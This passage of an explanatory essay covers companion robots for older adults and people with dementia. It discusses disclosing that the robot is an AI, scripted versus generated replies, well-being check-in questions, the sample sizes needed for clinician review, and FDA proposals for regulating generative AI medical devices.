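When a user asks whether they are talking to an AI, the question can sound like small talk, so a designer who leaves small talk to the model might let it answer. A Ghent team showed how this can go wrong when it told its model never to say it was an AI. A scripted answer avoids the problem and takes almost no effort. The FDA's advisers agreed that an AI system should make clear that it is not a human therapist.

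A study from Singapore suggests that honesty need not put people off. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that 140 adults aged 60 to 89 talked with Ami Chat, a spoken chatbot that uses a language model and a cartoon avatar of a friendly Singaporean woman. Participants were less inclined to use it if they perceived it as more human-like, and more inclined if they found it authentic and the conversation reciprocal and socially close.

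The result is an association in a survey about one chatbot, Ami Chat, so it can't show that making the chatbot less human-like would increase its use. People who already disliked the idea of an artificial companion might have been more troubled by its human features. The headline suggests a preference between two chatbots, but the survey didn't test that. The study is modest evidence that a robot loses little by telling people it is a robot.

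Scripted lines can also mislead. Hsu and colleagues' robot introduced itself as "your robot friend" and said at the end, "This was fun for me." One participant believed the robot had thoughts of its own, even though the researcher choosing its lines was sitting beside it. A scripted answer also has to be true of the particular system. If staff read the transcripts, "No, I'm a robot" is incomplete, and "I'm a robot, but a nurse may read what you tell me" would be more honest.

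One true answer may not change how people treat the robot afterwards. Therabot's developer says its design continuously signals that it is a tool. A member of the FDA committee argued that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much, and that regulators may need to limit what such systems are allowed to do. The robot's advice about tablets has to be right because Ruth may follow it even if she knows that her companion is a robot.

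### "I'm fine"

The last remark contains nothing a detector could flag. Ruth may really be fine, or she may have spoken to nobody for four days and not want to be a burden.

Lima, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Feasibility of Conversational Robots for Dementia Care in India*, tested a fixed set of well-being questions with 11 people with mild to moderate dementia in Chennai. A smart speaker asked about mood, sleep, fatigue, anxiety, plans for the day and what they had eaten for breakfast. It asked for details if someone expressed concern, so a person who said "I'm fine" to everything would have got no follow-up. Participants were positively engaged for a median of more than 94 per cent of the time. The study measured engagement and acceptance, so it doesn't show whether the questions uncovered problems.

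The breakfast question was meant to prompt a recent memory, but it could also help with Ruth. "I'm fine" doesn't answer it, and "I couldn't be bothered" might be the first sign that something is wrong. "Who have you talked to since Tuesday?" would work similarly. An author can script such questions, and they are more likely to reveal a problem than "How are you?"

A model could write the follow-up and compare Ruth's answers with earlier ones. If she usually talks about slugs for five minutes and has said only "I'm fine" since Monday, the change is more informative than the words. But the model should stop after one follow-up, since Ruth is entitled to keep her mood to herself. She should also decide, while she is well, whom the robot may alert if it detects a change.

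The scripted questions are valuable because Ruth's words give no sign of risk. A designer who scripted only the moments that looked risky would have left this moment to the language model.

### What a clinician can approve in advance

All five cases depend on someone checking the robot's words or decisions before they reach Ruth or Edith. A clinician can check some parts more fully than others.

| Part of the robot | What a clinician can check before use |
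|---|---|
| Scripted lines | Every line |
| Lists of options and safety rules | The whole list |
| Prompt template | The instructions, but only examples of the replies |
| Detector for risky remarks | How often it errs on test remarks |
| Generated replies | A sample |

Suppose a clinician reads $n$ generated replies and finds nothing unsuitable. If a share $p$ of all replies is unsuitable and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that the share is below $p$, the clinician needs

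$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Ruling out a rate of one unsuitable reply in 1,000 therefore requires reading about 3,000 replies, which takes 12.5 hours at 15 seconds each. Even at that rate, Ruth's 600 replies a month would include an unsuitable one roughly every seven weeks. At the same reading speed, a reviewer could get through all 1,876 lines of Sun and colleagues' therapy script in about eight hours. This would cover everything the rule-based chatbot could say, but would not check whether it says each line at the right moment.

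A random sample also contains few crises, so reviewers have to stage them, for example by having people play patients who make remarks like Ruth's. If the company behind the language model updates it, the clinician's sample comes from a model the robot no longer uses.

Regulators face the same difficulty. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), prepared for a November 2025 meeting, refers to products with "unbounded outputs". At the time, the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices, none of which used AI. By September 2026, it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none with generative AI, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. However, a pilot scheme lets some companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. One participant offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone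 calls with an AI voice agent, which is close to what a talking robot might do.

Many companion robots may never need authorisation. US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as treating a disease, and excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. A robot sold to treat depression would probably count as a device, while one sold for companionship might not.

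In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the discussion paper would assess each function's risk on two scales. One runs from giving information, through directing someone's actions, to acting without supervision. The other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A comment on Ruth's tomatoes would score low on both, and an instruction to skip her tablet would score much higher. This resembles the designers' rule and has a similar weakness, because someone has to classify the small talk before anyone knows what Ruth will say.

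The paper also suggests assessing generative devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then supervised practice and regular re-evaluation. The methods include trials with people playing patients and, after release, clinicians' reviews of output samples. Lenz points out that the paper does not discuss how to write the requirements that would determine the pass marks, which has to happen before any testing. With a script, the requirement can be the exact words. For a generated reply to Ruth's remark about not waking up, someone would have to specify what every acceptable answer must contain, such as a direct question about suicide and an offer to contact a person.

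Under the paper's approach, the robot's manufacturer would have to test the finished device, even if another company supplied the language model. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in that model, for example through contracts or technical controls. The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has proposed this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

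None of this is binding yet. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. Covington expects that formal policy could take several months or years.

In the meantime, users and their families can approve some things themselves. In *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, a pilot trial with 30 older adults who had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, half received a 12-week programme through an Amazon smart display. Each first met a psychologist by video call, with a care partner, and chose two or three personal goals. Researchers then entered the programme into the software. Edith and her family could use a similar meeting to decide what a robot should say when she asks for Tom, while she can still take part.
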